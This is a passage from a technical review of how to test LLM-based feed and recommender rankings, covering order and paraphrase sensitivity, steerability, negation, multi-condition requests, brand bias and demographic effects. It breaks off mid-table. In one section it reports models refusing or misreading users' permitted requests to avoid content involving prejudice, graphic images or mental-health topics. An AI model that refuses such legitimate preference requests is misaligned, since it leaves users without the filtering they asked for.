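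Always listing the candidates in the same order, such as by post number, makes a ranking repeatable but doesn't remove the bias. A post in a favoured position gets the same undeserved advantage every time, and loses it when a new post pushes it down the list. In *Do Evidence-Reading Diagnostics Improve Interface Selection in Small LLM Recommenders?*, Chen and Li (2026) ranked eight candidates in four fixed orders, each moving the whole list along by two places, and averaged the results. This arrangement is better because it is repeatable and also places every candidate in four different positions.

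### Removing the cause

These remedies reduce the effects of order, but the model remains sensitive to it. *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) describes InvariRank, which changes how the model processes the list.

A typical language model processes text from left to right, and each token can use information from the tokens before it through a mechanism called attention. If the post about the library reopening comes third in the prompt, the two posts before it affect how the model represents it, whereas no other post does if it comes first. InvariRank blocks attention between candidates, so each one can use only its own text and the shared text at the start, which contains the instructions and the person's history.

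Distance also affects how strongly a model connects two pieces of text, so blocking attention is not enough. Suppose the shared text takes up positions 1 to 400 and each post takes up 50 positions. The first post then takes up positions 401 to 450 and the fifth 601 to 650, so the fifth is further from the person's history, which can change its score. InvariRank gives every post positions 401 to 450, as if each came directly after the history.

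Bito and colleagues tested the two changes separately, using Llama 3.2 3B on lists of 25 films. All four versions in the table had training in ranking:

| Version | Tau | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0.886 | 0.768 |
| Same positions only | 0.539 | 0.247 |
| Blocked attention only | 0.919 | 0.730 |
| Both | 0.988 | 0.726 |

Giving the posts the same positions made the ranking much less stable on its own, presumably because the model still processed the posts together but with overlapping positions. Blocking attention produced most of the improvement, and adding shared positions removed most of the remaining variation. With both changes, tau should in principle be exactly 1. The small shortfall is probably due to numerical rounding.

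InvariRank needs only one pass, but it lowers accuracy. For the Llama model, NDCG@10 fell from 0.849 to 0.817 for films and from 0.411 to 0.387 for books. When Zhang and colleagues tested a reranker based on InvariRank, tau for films improved by a similar amount, from 0.845 to 0.992, but accuracy fell more. NDCG@10 fell from 0.829 to 0.784 for films and from 0.618 to 0.510 for books.

Ordinary training had already made the model much more stable, since tau for the untrained Llama model was only 0.54 on films. But the trained models put a suitable film in the top ten for every list, so the test was easy for them. Rankings of closely matched candidates would probably be less stable.

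InvariRank also doesn't compare items with each other. Each score depends only on the shared text and one item, so in effect the model scores items one at a time but processes the shared text only once. Like any method that scores items separately, it can't detect repetition, so a request for variety would need a separate step. Developers also need access to the model's internals to block attention, which rules out most models offered over the internet. With those models, they can get the same independence from order by scoring each item in a separate call.

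### What training and instructions can do

Training can also discourage a model from depending on the order of a list. Zhang and colleagues had a model score each list in two orders during training and penalized it when the scores differed. They then tested 50 orders of each list. Before this training, 12% of irrelevant films usually ranked outside the top five but reached it in at least one order. Afterward, 0.7% did. NDCG@10 fell to 0.777, slightly below the result for InvariRank.

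Shuffling the training lists without a penalty had almost no effect, and 11.7% of the films still reached the top five. Qiao and colleagues also found that random shuffling left some bias. They reduced it further by balancing the positions in which each passage appeared and giving more weight in training to rarer movements between input and output positions. After these changes, shuffling the candidates lowered average accuracy on a set of search benchmarks by 0.4 points out of 100, compared with 1.8 for a similar model without them.

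Telling the model to ignore the candidates' order is easier but doesn't work. Zhang and colleagues moved irrelevant films through all 25 positions in the prompt and found that their average rank varied by 3.1 places. They then tried five instructions, including one that described the candidates as an unordered set and one with numbered rules. The variation stayed between 2.9 and 3.2 places.

### Tests on newer models

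Most of the models in these order studies are small, but using larger ones may not help much. Zhang and colleagues found no steady improvement as models grew from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, and the plain prompt was also unstable with the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

The most current evidence comes from Lyu and Xia, who gave the same films and TV products in three orders to Decisions, running on GPT-6-Luna, and its competitor Jev. With 20 candidates, switching from one order to another moved the item the person later chose into or out of the top ten for 34.9% of people with Decisions and 26.8% with Jev. With two random rankings, this would happen for 50% of people. Repeating the same order gave stable results, so the changes came from the order and not from chance.

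Average accuracy hardly changed between orders because about as many people lost a good recommendation as gained one. A developer who checks only the average would not notice that individual recommendations had changed.

With 200 candidates, the figures fell to 7.5% and 4.8%, but mainly because the right item rarely reached the top ten in any order. Among people for whom it reached the top ten at least once, its accuracy score was the same in all three orders for only 5.9% with Decisions and 20.2% with Jev.

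Lyu and Xia did not test the effect of order on GPT-6-Sol, the most accurate model in their comparison. Rankings for written requests with clear answers, such as "no crime stories", should depend less on order than the purchase predictions in this test did, but developers would need to check this for their own requests.

### Different words for the same wish

The wording of a request can affect recommendations more than chance variation does. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to recommend products and services, with web search switched on. They compared the lists of recommended brands using the Jaccard index, the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The last column converts the index into the number of brands that two lists of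 ten would share.

| Comparison | Jaccard index | Brands shared, of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, run again | 0.50 to 0.61 | 6.7 to 7.6 |
| Same prompt, the other company's model | 0.33 | 5.0 |
| Different words, same meaning | 0.29 | 4.5 |
| A condition added | 0.135 | 2.4 |

Changing "best CRM" to "top CRM" (customer relationship management software), for example, rewords the request without changing its meaning. Asking for a CRM for a small start-up adds a condition, so the list should change. Relative to the results for identical prompts, rewording moved the list about 60% as far as adding a condition did (a rough calculation from the averages). If a feed behaved this way, someone who edited a request could hardly tell whether the new meaning or just the new wording had changed the results.

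A feed with a fixed list of candidates should be more stable, because part of this instability comes from the search. Different wording brings up different web pages, and therefore different brands. The gap is large, and having the models reason for longer did not close it. An independent repeat would still be useful, because the researchers work at Unusual, a company that deals with how brands appear in AI answers, and they use the results to criticize a common way of tracking those appearances.

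In *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, Gan and Dong (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-8B without web search. They gave each model 25 films or songs from a person's history and reworded the instruction in three ways, such as "Choose movies this viewer is likely to enjoy". They measured how much the recommendations changed on a scale from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common, giving more weight to the top places. The average change was between 0.45 and 0.61. GPT-5.6 Terra's lists changed slightly more than those of the much smaller Qwen model.

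Some of this may be random variation, since Gan and Dong didn't report how much the lists changed when they repeated the same prompt. The models could also name any film or song, which leaves far more room for change than ranking 25 given items. Neither study tested a reworded personal request on a fixed list of candidates, which is the case that matters most for a feed.

Training might make models less sensitive to wording, but the evidence is thin. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to give similar answers to similar questions about jobs and investments. The only variation they tested was whether the question came from a man or a woman. They also measured similarity by entropy, here meaning how varied the symbols in an answer are, so two answers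 that recommend completely different jobs can have the same entropy. For job questions, the gap between answers to men and women fell from 0.06 to zero, but it was not statistically significant even before training. A more direct method would adapt the penalty that Zhang and colleagues used, so that a model learns to give each post the same score for two wordings of a request.

In the meantime, a system can interpret the request once and save the result. If "no crime stories" and "leave out crime news" become the same profile entry, the ranking model receives the same text either way. The first interpretation can still be wrong, but the person can see and correct it. In designs such as PILOT, the language model never ranks posts, so the problem can arise only in interpretation and labelling.

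### Repeats and updates

When a model writes out its answer, it usually chooses among likely tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Setting it to zero removes most of the randomness, but Jack and colleagues cite research showing that commercial models can still give different answers to identical prompts. Rankings taken from probabilities over a fixed list are more repeatable, as in Lyu and Xia's tests. Live web search makes rankings less repeatable because the search results can change.

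Model updates are harder to study because providers often replace a model without keeping the old one available for comparison. The closest evidence comes from comparing providers. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) reports a Jaccard index of 0.35 between two providers' recommendations, compared with 0.50 to 0.61 for repeats of the same prompt. An update from the same provider may change the recommendations less, but a developer can't assume so. Where possible, the system should request a specific version of the model and keep using it until a new version has passed the same tests.

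Changes to the developer's prompt need the same care, because the prompts that Kusano and colleagues tested sometimes improved one model's results and worsened another's.

### A test protocol

A developer can test all these sources of variation with a few hundred saved requests. The numbers here are suggestions:

1. **Save the cases.** Take 200 real requests, each with the 25 candidates that the system retrieved for it.
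2. **Repeat.** Run each prompt five times without changing anything.
3. **Shuffle.** Run each request with its candidates in 20 random orders.
4. **Paraphrase.** Run five rewordings of each request, with the candidates in their original order.
5. **Change the meaning.** Run one edited version of each request that should produce a different ranking.

This takes 31 calls per request, or 6,200 in all. At the price Gruber reports for GPT-6 Luna, the whole test would cost less than $6, which is cheap enough to rerun it before every change of model or prompt.

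The repeats are the baseline for judging the shuffles. If two repeats differ by one post in the top ten and two shuffles differ by three, order matters. If shuffles differ no more than repeats do, order probably doesn't matter. Chen and Li varied wording and order together in six extra prompts, so their test can detect instability but can't show whether wording or order caused it.

The edited request in step 5 guards against a system that is stable because it ignores what people write. The ranking should change more when the stated preference changes than when the same preference is paraphrased.

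People should check that the paraphrases mean the same thing. "Less crime", for example, is not a paraphrase of "no crime". The model being tested shouldn't write the paraphrases. *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) warns that Claude Opus 4.7 may have had an advantage in a test for which it also wrote reworded questions.

Kendall's tau is useful for comparing methods, but it counts a swap between places 24 and 25 as much as one between places 1 and 2. For a feed that shows ten posts, the number of visible posts that change is easier to interpret. A swap between two posts that suit the request almost equally well does little harm. Exact ties need a rule that doesn't depend on the order of the posts in the prompt, such as sorting by base score.

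The developer should choose the pass mark before running the test. For example:

- Between two shuffles or two paraphrases, no more than one of the ten visible posts changes on average.
- Three or more change for no more than 5% of requests.
- A post that breaks a hard constraint never appears.

The 5% limit is needed because the average change can be small even when a few people's rankings change a lot. The last rule needs a large test because even if none of the 200 requests fails, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5%. Margins of error should be calculated with each request as one case, since 20 rankings of the same list are not independent.

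Chen and Li's analysis plan counted an extra set of diagnostic tests as worthwhile only if it improved NDCG@5 by at least 0.005. The measured change was −0.0019, with a 95% interval from −0.0046 to 0.0004. This fixed threshold let them conclude that the tests had missed the target, not just that the result was uncertain, because the whole interval lay below 0.005. However, they couldn't establish whether anyone had consulted earlier results from some of the same data before the plan was final. Saving a dated copy of the threshold before the first run avoids that doubt.

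If the ranking changes when the posts are shuffled, the developer can average the results from several orders or score each post separately. If it changes when the request is paraphrased, the system should probably save its interpretation of the request and show it to the person. If it changes even when the same prompt is repeated, the developer should lower the temperature or compute the ranking from the model's probabilities, then run the other tests again.

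## Testing whether the ranking follows the request

A stable ranking may not depend on the request at all, so developers have to change the request to test whether the ranking follows it. They edit the profile, have the system rank the same items again, and check whether the items named in the edit moved in the requested direction while the others kept their order.

### Counting the pairs that moved

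A common measure is AUC, short for "area under the curve". To calculate it for a tag such as "horror", a program looks at every pair that consists of one item with the tag and one without it:

AUC = pairs in which the tagged item ranks higher / all such pairs

AUC is 1 if all the tagged items come first, 0 if they all come last, and about 0.5 if the order has nothing to do with the tag. The test result is the AUC after the edit minus the AUC before it. This difference should be positive when the person asked for more of the tagged items and negative when they asked for fewer.

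In the example of calm town news, raising the weight of the request from 0 to 1 changed the order from A, C, E, B, D to B, D, C, A, E. Pairing each of the two calm town news posts, B and D, with each of the other three gives six pairs. The AUC for calm town news rose from 0 to 1, a perfect result. Only A is a crime story, so that tag has four pairs, and its AUC fell from 1 to 0.25. Both changes are in the right direction, but the crime story is still in the feed. AUC therefore suits soft preferences, while for a hard constraint the developer should count the forbidden items that people would see.

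AUC also gives a swap near the bottom of a list the same weight as one at the top. Öncel and colleagues instead measured the share of the top 20 films that belonged to a genre before and after an edit, which is closer to what a person notices. They added or removed one genre at a time, and the recommendations generally changed as intended. Drama was harder to shift, probably because half the films in the catalogue are dramas and many of those also belong to other genres.

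### Ninety-four film tags

Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026), in *SteerEval*, tested a much wider range of requests, using 19 genres and 75 content warnings from Does the Dog Die, a website where visitors vote on whether a film contains something upsetting. A film counted as having a warning if more than 75% of the votes were yes.

For each tag, they ran the test with ten people from the MovieLens data:

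1. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a paragraph about the person's taste, based on their first 50 ratings.
2. The system ranked 100 films of similar popularity, 50 with the tag and 50 without.
3. A program added one sentence to the profile, such as "The user does not want to see movies where the dog dies."
4. The system ranked the same 100 films again.

They compared two ways of ranking. In one, Llama predicted the person's rating of each film from the profile, the title and a short description. The other used the similarity between the embeddings of the profile and the film. With 50 films of each kind there are 2,500 pairs, so the changes in AUC convert into numbers of pairs:

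| Ranking method | Asked for more | Asked for less |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | +0.0476 (119 pairs) | −0.0266 (67 pairs) |
| Embedding similarity | +0.0636 (159 pairs) | +0.0473 (118 pairs, the wrong way) |

The language model usually moved films in the right direction, succeeding for 89 of the 94 tags when the profile's request was for more and for 76 when it was for less. But a change of 67 pairs means the unwanted films fell by an average of only 1.3 places in a list of 100, which few people would notice.

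The researchers calculated that the results are highly significant, but they treated all 940 tests as independent even though the same ten people took part throughout. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model from 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models, though the failure of the embeddings is more general.

### Why naming a topic attracts it

An embedding mainly reflects what a text is about. "No crime stories" is about crime stories, and the word "no" changes its embedding only slightly. A profile that rejects crime stories can therefore be closer to a crime report than a profile that never mentions crime.

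*Omni-Embed-Audio* (2026) isolates this effect in a search for sound recordings. Four models received the same queries with and without an exclusion, such as "male speech" and "male speech without a female voice". Adding the exclusion made every model worse at ranking the right recording above the unwanted one, and their scores fell from 43–55 to 16–31.

Training contributes to the problem. Embedding models learn from queries paired with right and wrong documents, but according to *Your Prompt Should Do More* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026), the wrong documents rarely include texts that closely resemble the query without answering it. A model can therefore do well by matching subjects and largely ignoring instructions. In a test on science questions, a string of random letters was among the best-performing instructions for one of the strongest models. When the researchers added paraphrases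 of each query as wrong answers in training, the models followed instructions much better, with little effect on other tasks.

Other remedies leave the embedding model unchanged. Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, have a language model pick out the excluded part of a request, then subtract each document's similarity to it:

score = similarity to the whole request − β × similarity to the excluded part

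This resembles RecBot's attenuator. They tested it with four embedding models on 3,452 queries, such as one that asked for the location of one airport without mentioning another. The table shows how often each kind of document reached the top five:

| β | Right document | Excluded document |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 73–89% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 62–81% |
| 0.2 | 93–94% | 51–69% |
| 0.3 | 93–94% | 39–54% |

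A moderate penalty barely affects how often the right document appears in the top results, but the excluded document still appears there about half the time. With a strong penalty (β = 1), the excluded document appeared for only 3% to 4% of queries, but the right document appeared for only 78% to 84%. Some of the right documents mention the excluded subject in passing, so a strong penalty pushes them down too. In the town feed, a reader who excludes crime could miss the library reopening because the guest of honour writes crime novels.

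A system can also leave the exclusion out of the search, then check each result against it with a yes-or-no question. In tests by Kim and colleagues, removing the exclusion from the query substantially reduced unwanted results but also lost some correct ones, apparently because the shorter query had less context. A feed can make up for this by retrieving more candidates.

Recommenders that learn from written profiles need examples of dislikes in their training data. Öncel and colleagues changed "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror" in people's profiles, and the share of horror films in the recommendations fell consistently only when the model had trained on profiles that included dislikes. *CORE* (2026) similarly concludes that rerankers that match images with text need training examples with negation to remain sensitive to it. Training an embedding model to imitate such a reranker (distillation)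 raised its average score on tests of fine distinctions from 0.609 to 0.666, but didn't solve the problem.

### Newer tests of "not"

A language model that reads the request and the item together is more likely to account for the word "not". NevIR, a widely used test, consists of pairs of passages that are almost identical except for a negation. Each pair comes with two questions, one for each passage. A system has to match both questions to the right passages, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

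*Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that most of the search models in the original study did no better than chance. Language models that rank a whole list did best, but still worse than people. Training on NevIR did not reliably improve results on another set of queries with exclusions, nor did training on that set reliably improve results on NevIR. A model that scores well after such training may therefore have learned only one style of question.

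*Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) placed these passages among ordinary search results. A combination of three conventional search methods got both questions right for only 10.8% of pairs, because it tended to rank the same passage higher for both questions. Reranking the top 20 results with Qwen3 14B raised this to 59.0%. When each question was counted separately, the share of correct choices rose from 52.3% to 77.5%.

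Their results also show why a developer should check items' positions in the ranking as well as which one comes first. One ranker, trained only on the pairs, chose the right passage slightly more often than conventional search did, but ranked it 92nd on average, compared with 4th for conventional search. If a feed ranked the library reopening 92nd and the crime report 107th, the order would be right, but the reader would see neither.

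Qwen rated passages from 0 to 4 and gave both passages in a pair the same grade 27% of the time. The conventional search score then determined the order, and these ties account for 61% of the remaining errors. A finer score, such as one calculated from the model's probabilities, might break more of these ties. The largest current models would probably do better on the whole test, but feeds often use small models to save money, so developers need to run the test on the model they plan to use.

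### When the ranker lacks the facts

A short description of a film seldom reveals whether the dog dies. When people in Zhou and colleagues' test asked not to see such films, AUC changed by only −0.0011, or about three pairs in 2,500. To find out how much missing information mattered, the researchers added a statement to each film's description that said whether the tag applied:

| Tags | More, usual description | More, tag stated | Less, usual description | Less, tag stated |
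|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genres | +0.1095 | +0.1660 | −0.0654 | −0.1504 |
| Content warnings | +0.0320 | +0.1211 | −0.0168 | −0.1721 |
| All | +0.0476 | +0.1302 | −0.0266 | −0.1677 |

Requests for less had about six times as much effect once the model had this information, and ten times as much for content warnings. The wording of the requests was the same, so most of the weakness came from missing facts rather than a failure to interpret "does not want". A larger model has more information about famous films, but it can't infer from a headline what happens in a video posted an hour ago. To honour such requests, a platform should label items from their full text, subtitles or viewers' reports before ranking them.

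Giving the model the facts was not enough, however. A change of −0.1677 corresponds to 419 pairs. If the original order was unrelated to the tag, it ranked the unwanted film higher in about 1,250 pairs, so the model corrected only about a third of them, even though it had the labels. A filter using the same labels would have removed all 50 unwanted films.

### Refusals and stronger wording

Zhou and colleagues excluded 53 of their 128 content warnings from the main results. For each of these, more than a quarter of the model's responses either badly misread the tag or contained a refusal. This happened most often when the profile asked for more of something involving prejudice, graphic images or certain mental health topics. Including these tags hardly changes the averages, but a user who makes one of these requests may still find that it fails.

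People with the strongest reasons to avoid a subject have to name it, and naming it may cause the model to refuse. The system might then save the refusal in the profile instead of the person's rule. Saving the person's own sentence, rather than a model's rewrite, removes one way this can happen. The interface should also show when it has not accepted a request. For example, Guo and colleagues report that Instagram's system displays an error if its safety checks reject an interest someone has typed.

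The form of the edit also made a difference in the film test:

| Edit to the profile | Asked for more | Asked for less |
|---|---|---|
| Add a standard sentence | +0.0476 | −0.0266 |
| Add a sentence written by the model | +0.0417 | −0.0198 |
| Have the model rewrite the whole profile | +0.0589 | −0.0379 |

A rewrite may work best because it removes older statements that conflict with the request. Someone who adds "no war films" to a paragraph that praises historical epics leaves the model with contradictory instructions.

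Stronger wording helped a little. Asking for "only" films with a tag raised AUC by 0.0569, compared with 0.0471 for "more". Asking for "no" such films lowered it by 0.0330, or about 83 pairs, so the model treated a request to exclude these films as little more than a mild dislike.

### Whether other preferences survive

An edit about horror should not stop the ranking from reflecting the person's other tastes. Each list of 100 films included the one the person watched next. Zhou and colleagues compared that film's rank before and after the edit, counting only the 50 films that matched it in having or lacking the tag. This keeps the intended movement of the whole group from affecting the measure.

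In three of the four situations, the person's next film moved by less than one place on average. In the fourth, the person asked for more of a tag that their next film had, and the film fell from 21st to 24th of the 50. The researchers consider this drop small and conclude that earlier preferences largely survive. But a random order would put the film at 25.5 on average, so the edit removed about three-quarters of the ranker's modest advantage over chance. A comedy fan who asks for more horror might get plenty of horror without the horror comedies they would like best.

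### Several conditions at once

The tags in the film test were single subjects, while "Calm news about my town. No crime stories." contains three conditions. Ahmed and Musaddiq (2026), in *Every Clause Counts*, have a small model answer a separate question about each condition, then multiply the probabilities. For the five posts, this might give (the numbers are invented):

| Post | About the town | Calm | Not crime | Product | Average |
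|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, library reopening | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| B, new bus route | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| E, celebrity video | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| C, national political quarrel | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.37 |
| A, local crime report | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.42 |

A post that fails even one condition ranks low with the product. With the average, the crime report ranks above the quarrel because being local makes up for being a crime story.

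The method was tested on InfoSearch, a set of search queries with conditions on attributes such as the intended reader, the source or the language. Each condition has a reversed version, so documents for beginners should rise in the ranking when the query asks for them and fall when it excludes them. The main score rewards a system when both happen. Asking the model separate questions scored 50.9, compared with a published 33.5 for GPT-4o ranking whole lists. GPT-4o is an old model, so a more useful comparison used the same small model for both approaches on 300 queries, where separate questions scored 47.6 and one combined question scored 32.9. Most InfoSearch queries add only one condition to a topic, so the evidence for longer requests is indirect.

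A second measure, meant to be stricter, favoured the combined question by 37.0 to 20.3 because it doesn't suit the method of asking separate questions. It checks whether a matching document's raw score rises when the condition is added, but this method multiplies the score by a probability, which can never raise it. The library reopening could move from fifth place to first while its score fell slightly. When Ahmed and Musaddiq calculated the same measure from ranks, separate questions did better, by 67.0 to 52.0. Developers who compare rankings before and after a request should therefore compare places rather than scores.

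The method is cheap because the model describes each document once and reuses the description for later queries. The full test cost about $10, or two-thirds of a cent per query with a condition. Much of that was spent on requests for the most recent documents, where the model compared every pair of candidates by date, using 9,900 calls per query. These comparisons slightly worsened the results, and a program could have sorted the documents by date instead.

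Multiplying probabilities also makes long requests very strict. A post that meets five conditions with a probability of 0.8 each scores only 0.33. This adds to the problem of over-specified requests, because missing a mild preference about length can lower a post's score as much as breaking a ban. One solution is to multiply only the probabilities for essential conditions and average the rest.

To test a request with three conditions, a developer can collect posts for all eight combinations of met and unmet conditions. If posts that miss only one condition, such as "calm", rank as high as posts that meet all three, the system has ignored that condition. A single score for the whole request would not show which condition was ignored.

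### Exceptions, proportions and limits on time

Exceptions don't fit into a list of separate conditions. If someone wants no crime stories except those about Mill Street, multiplying "not crime" by "about Mill Street" would remove the rest of the town's news. The system has to combine the two answers first:

chance of keeping a post = 1 − P(crime) × (1 − P(Mill Street))

With invented probabilities of 0.99 for crime and 0.95 for Mill Street, the result for "Two arrested after Mill Street break-in" is 0.95. For a post about a crime elsewhere in town, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.02, it is 0.03. A test needs four kinds of posts: crime on Mill Street, crime elsewhere, other news about Mill Street, and other news from elsewhere. Only the posts about crime elsewhere should disappear, and the exception should not raise other news about Mill Street in the ranking.

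A request for "half old films, half new" is about the whole list, so AUC can't measure whether the ranking meets it. If old films rank so high that they fill the screen, their AUC will be excellent even though the person wanted half the films to be new. The developer should instead compare the share of each kind in the visible feed with the share requested.

Sato (2026), in *AgentRecommender*, tested such requests with GPT-5.6 Luna as an agent that works on the user's side, without access to the platform's data. It started with the ten items that a recommender showed beside a film or product, opened eight further items to see what the recommender showed beside those, and chose ten from everything it had found. The goal was exactly five of each kind:

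| Method | Films, old and new | Products, cheap and expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Original recommendations | 0% | 16% |
| Reordering the same ten items | 0% | 16% |
| Agent with a wider search | 68% | 64% |

Reordering made no difference because it can't change which ten items are on the list. The agent also had no release dates or prices, and had to estimate them from titles and product names. Sato suggests this is why searching further stopped helping for products. A platform already has the prices, so its program could fill five places from each group, provided that retrieval finds enough of both.

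People who ask for more of a topic usually want to see other things too. Instagram's system keeps a running count of how much of each requested topic a person has recently seen, and promotes the topic less as the count rises. In a six-day randomized test, updating this count in real time instead of daily and adjusting the limits led to 15.4% fewer days on which one topic flooded the feed.

Limits on time are harder still. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a person who doesn't want to be encouraged to watch more than two films a week, but their test doesn't cover such requests. No single ranking can satisfy this request, because the right ranking depends on what the person has already watched that week. The system has to track the time and count the films, which an ordinary program can do more reliably than a language model. The developer can test this by replaying a week of visits in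 which a third film is available after the person has watched two. The request is also ambiguous, since the system could hide all films after the second or just stop promoting them.

A test of even a simple request, such as "less of this", needs to run for weeks. Guo and colleagues compared Instagram's usual filter for unwanted topics with a version that also ranked similar posts from the ordinary recommender lower. With the stronger version, the share of unwanted topics that came back was 11.8% lower on the same day and 24.0% lower after 28 days. These reductions are relative, so they don't show how often the topics still returned, but they show that a one-day test can underestimate an improvement.

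### Who decides whether it worked

All these tests depend on someone or something deciding which items fit the request. Checking against tags is easy and repeatable, and the tags don't share the ranking model's mistakes. But they cover only subjects that somebody thought to tag, and they can't show what a particular person means by "calm".

A language model can judge whether results match almost any request, but its reliability depends on the question. For Instagram, Guo and colleagues used a model that took the video itself as input and judged whether it matched the interest the system had shown it for. This judge was separate from the model that selected the videos, which matters because a model that checks its own choices will repeat its errors. Different versions of the judge agreed with human labels on 93% to 98% of 137 examples. That set is small, and it doesn't represent everyday use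 because it included an unusually high number of difficult cases. The judge rated 87.2% of the sampled videos as on topic.

Predicting whether a particular person will like something is harder. In *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, Otero and Parapar (2026) had Llama 4 Scout predict ratings that 500 people had already given to films. Without plot summaries, its predictions were off by an average of 0.62 to 1.11 stars, depending on what it was given about the person. Ranking 31 versions of recommender systems by these predictions still produced almost the same order as ranking them by people's own ratings (Kendall's tau between 0.93 and 1), because errors about individual films largely cancel out when the test covers hundreds of people.

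Agreement fell to between 0.77 and 0.82 when the model also judged recommended films that people had not rated. Some of this disagreement may arise because the model's judgments are more accurate than the usual method, which counts every unrated film as a bad recommendation, but there are no human ratings to show how much. A model judge is therefore safer for choosing between two systems than for confirming that one person's request worked.

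Only the person who made the request can say whether a post is what they meant. When Instagram users rejected interests that the system had inferred, 41% of the rejections were for things they had watched but weren't interested in. A judge that relied on their viewing history would have made the same mistake.

The behavioural evidence is also mixed. Instagram users liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched an interest they had declared, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they also skipped the matching ones slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. The feature would therefore seem to improve the feed if a platform counted likes, but worsen it if the platform measured viewing time.

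When someone asks to see less of something, the main effect is to remove posts, and people can't judge the removal of posts they never see. A developer could therefore show each person ten posts, five that the request moved up and five that it removed, and ask whether each change was right. If a post about the library reopening was wrongly removed, the person will notice a mistake that rating the visible feed would not have revealed.

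## Influences on the ranking that the person did not ask for

A feed can follow the request "Calm news about my town. No crime stories." and still rank one suitable post above another for reasons the person never gave. A post may rank higher because it comes from a famous newspaper, or because its author wrote it to score well with the ranking model. Tests of whether the requested posts moved up would miss this, because both posts fit the request.

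### Well-known names

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, had four language models rank sets of five real product pages. On one page in each set, they changed only the names, including the brand, the product and the web address. Averaged over 24 shopping questions, that page ranked 3.21 under its real brand and 3.65 under an invented one. Most of this 0.44-place drop came from the brand and the rest from the product name. When they tried other real brands on the page, more popular brands ranked no higher than less popular ones. The models seem to rank unfamiliar names lower rather than popular ones higher.

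The effect is much stronger when nothing else separates the items. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) listed ten skincare products with the same price, rating and description. Nine of the brands were invented, and the models recommended the real one in all 670 trials. But the models chose an invented brand half the time once its rating was about 0.075 stars higher. Across the experiments, brand explained 1.2% of the variation in rankings, compared with 82.4% for ratings, prices and reviews. A name therefore matters mainly when items are otherwise close, as in a feed where many posts may fit a request about equally well.

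Results differ more when models name products from memory. In a separate test by Monaco and colleagues, AI search services mentioned or cited the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Turning on web search did not weaken the link between popularity and mentions. However, *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of popularity bias in six models. For hiking jackets, the models favoured premium brands such as Patagonia and never mentioned the large retailer L.L.Bean.

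The two studies' conclusions differ partly because the researchers used different measures of popularity. Monaco and colleagues counted Google searches, while Malthouse and colleagues used a market-research measure of how readily people think of a brand. In Malthouse and colleagues' study, Google search interest was the best predictor of which brands the models recommended (a correlation of 0.63), so the two studies' findings are more similar than their conclusions.

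Both studies also found that saying more about the buyer changes the results. A short description weakened the link with popularity by 9% to 18%, although one of the three descriptions had no statistically significant effect. The tool brand Craftsman rose from 0% of lists when the prompt was only a request for a cordless drill to 35% when the prompt described a suitable buyer. L.L.Bean rose only from 0% to 5%.

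### Machine-written text

Search models can rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with much the same content. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces this to training data. The documents labelled relevant differ from the others in fluency and in how specific their words are, and machine-written text differs from human text in similar ways, so a model can learn to rank passages partly by style. Two changes aimed at this problem reduced the bias.

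There is less evidence that language models prefer machine-written text when they read and judge whole texts. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a model judging relevance did not grade documents higher after a machine had rewritten them. Monaco and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rewrite product pages in three styles without changing the facts. The rewrites moved a page by only 0.02 places on average, and GPT-5.5 did not favour them more than the other models did. However, the original pages were company marketing, so the result may not apply to text written in a hurry, such as a neighbour's post about a bus route.

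In a feed, the risk is therefore greatest at retrieval, where an embedding search could drop the neighbour's post before it reaches a language model. Wording may also matter for sensitive subjects. Ghasemian and colleagues concluded from synthetic tests that language models rerank political videos by patterns in the language rather than by understanding the ideology.

### Traits such as gender and age

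Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, gave six openly available models the same viewing or reading history twice, once with the sentence "The user is a woman" and once with "The user is a man". The recommendations changed by an average of 0.45 for films and 0.68 for books, on a scale from 0 (identical lists) to 1 (no items in common).

The figure for films may mostly reflect ordinary instability, because in Gan and Dong's tests of other models, merely rewording the instruction changed the lists by 0.45 to 0.61 on a similar scale. Refusals can also inflate such figures. *HALF* (2025) notes that when a model refuses to answer a prompt that mentions a trait, the empty list looks like an extreme change in recommendations.

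Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026), in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, had three small models always choose the most likely next word, to remove random variation. They replaced "this user" with a pronoun or a role such as "a college student" or "a senior citizen", then measured how much each list overlapped with the neutral "this user" list. The gap in the table is the difference in overlap between the groups with the most and the least overlap in job recommendations. The ranges cover three instructions to be fair.

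| Model | Gender gap, plain prompt | Gender gap, told to be fair | Age gap, plain prompt | Age gap, told to be fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
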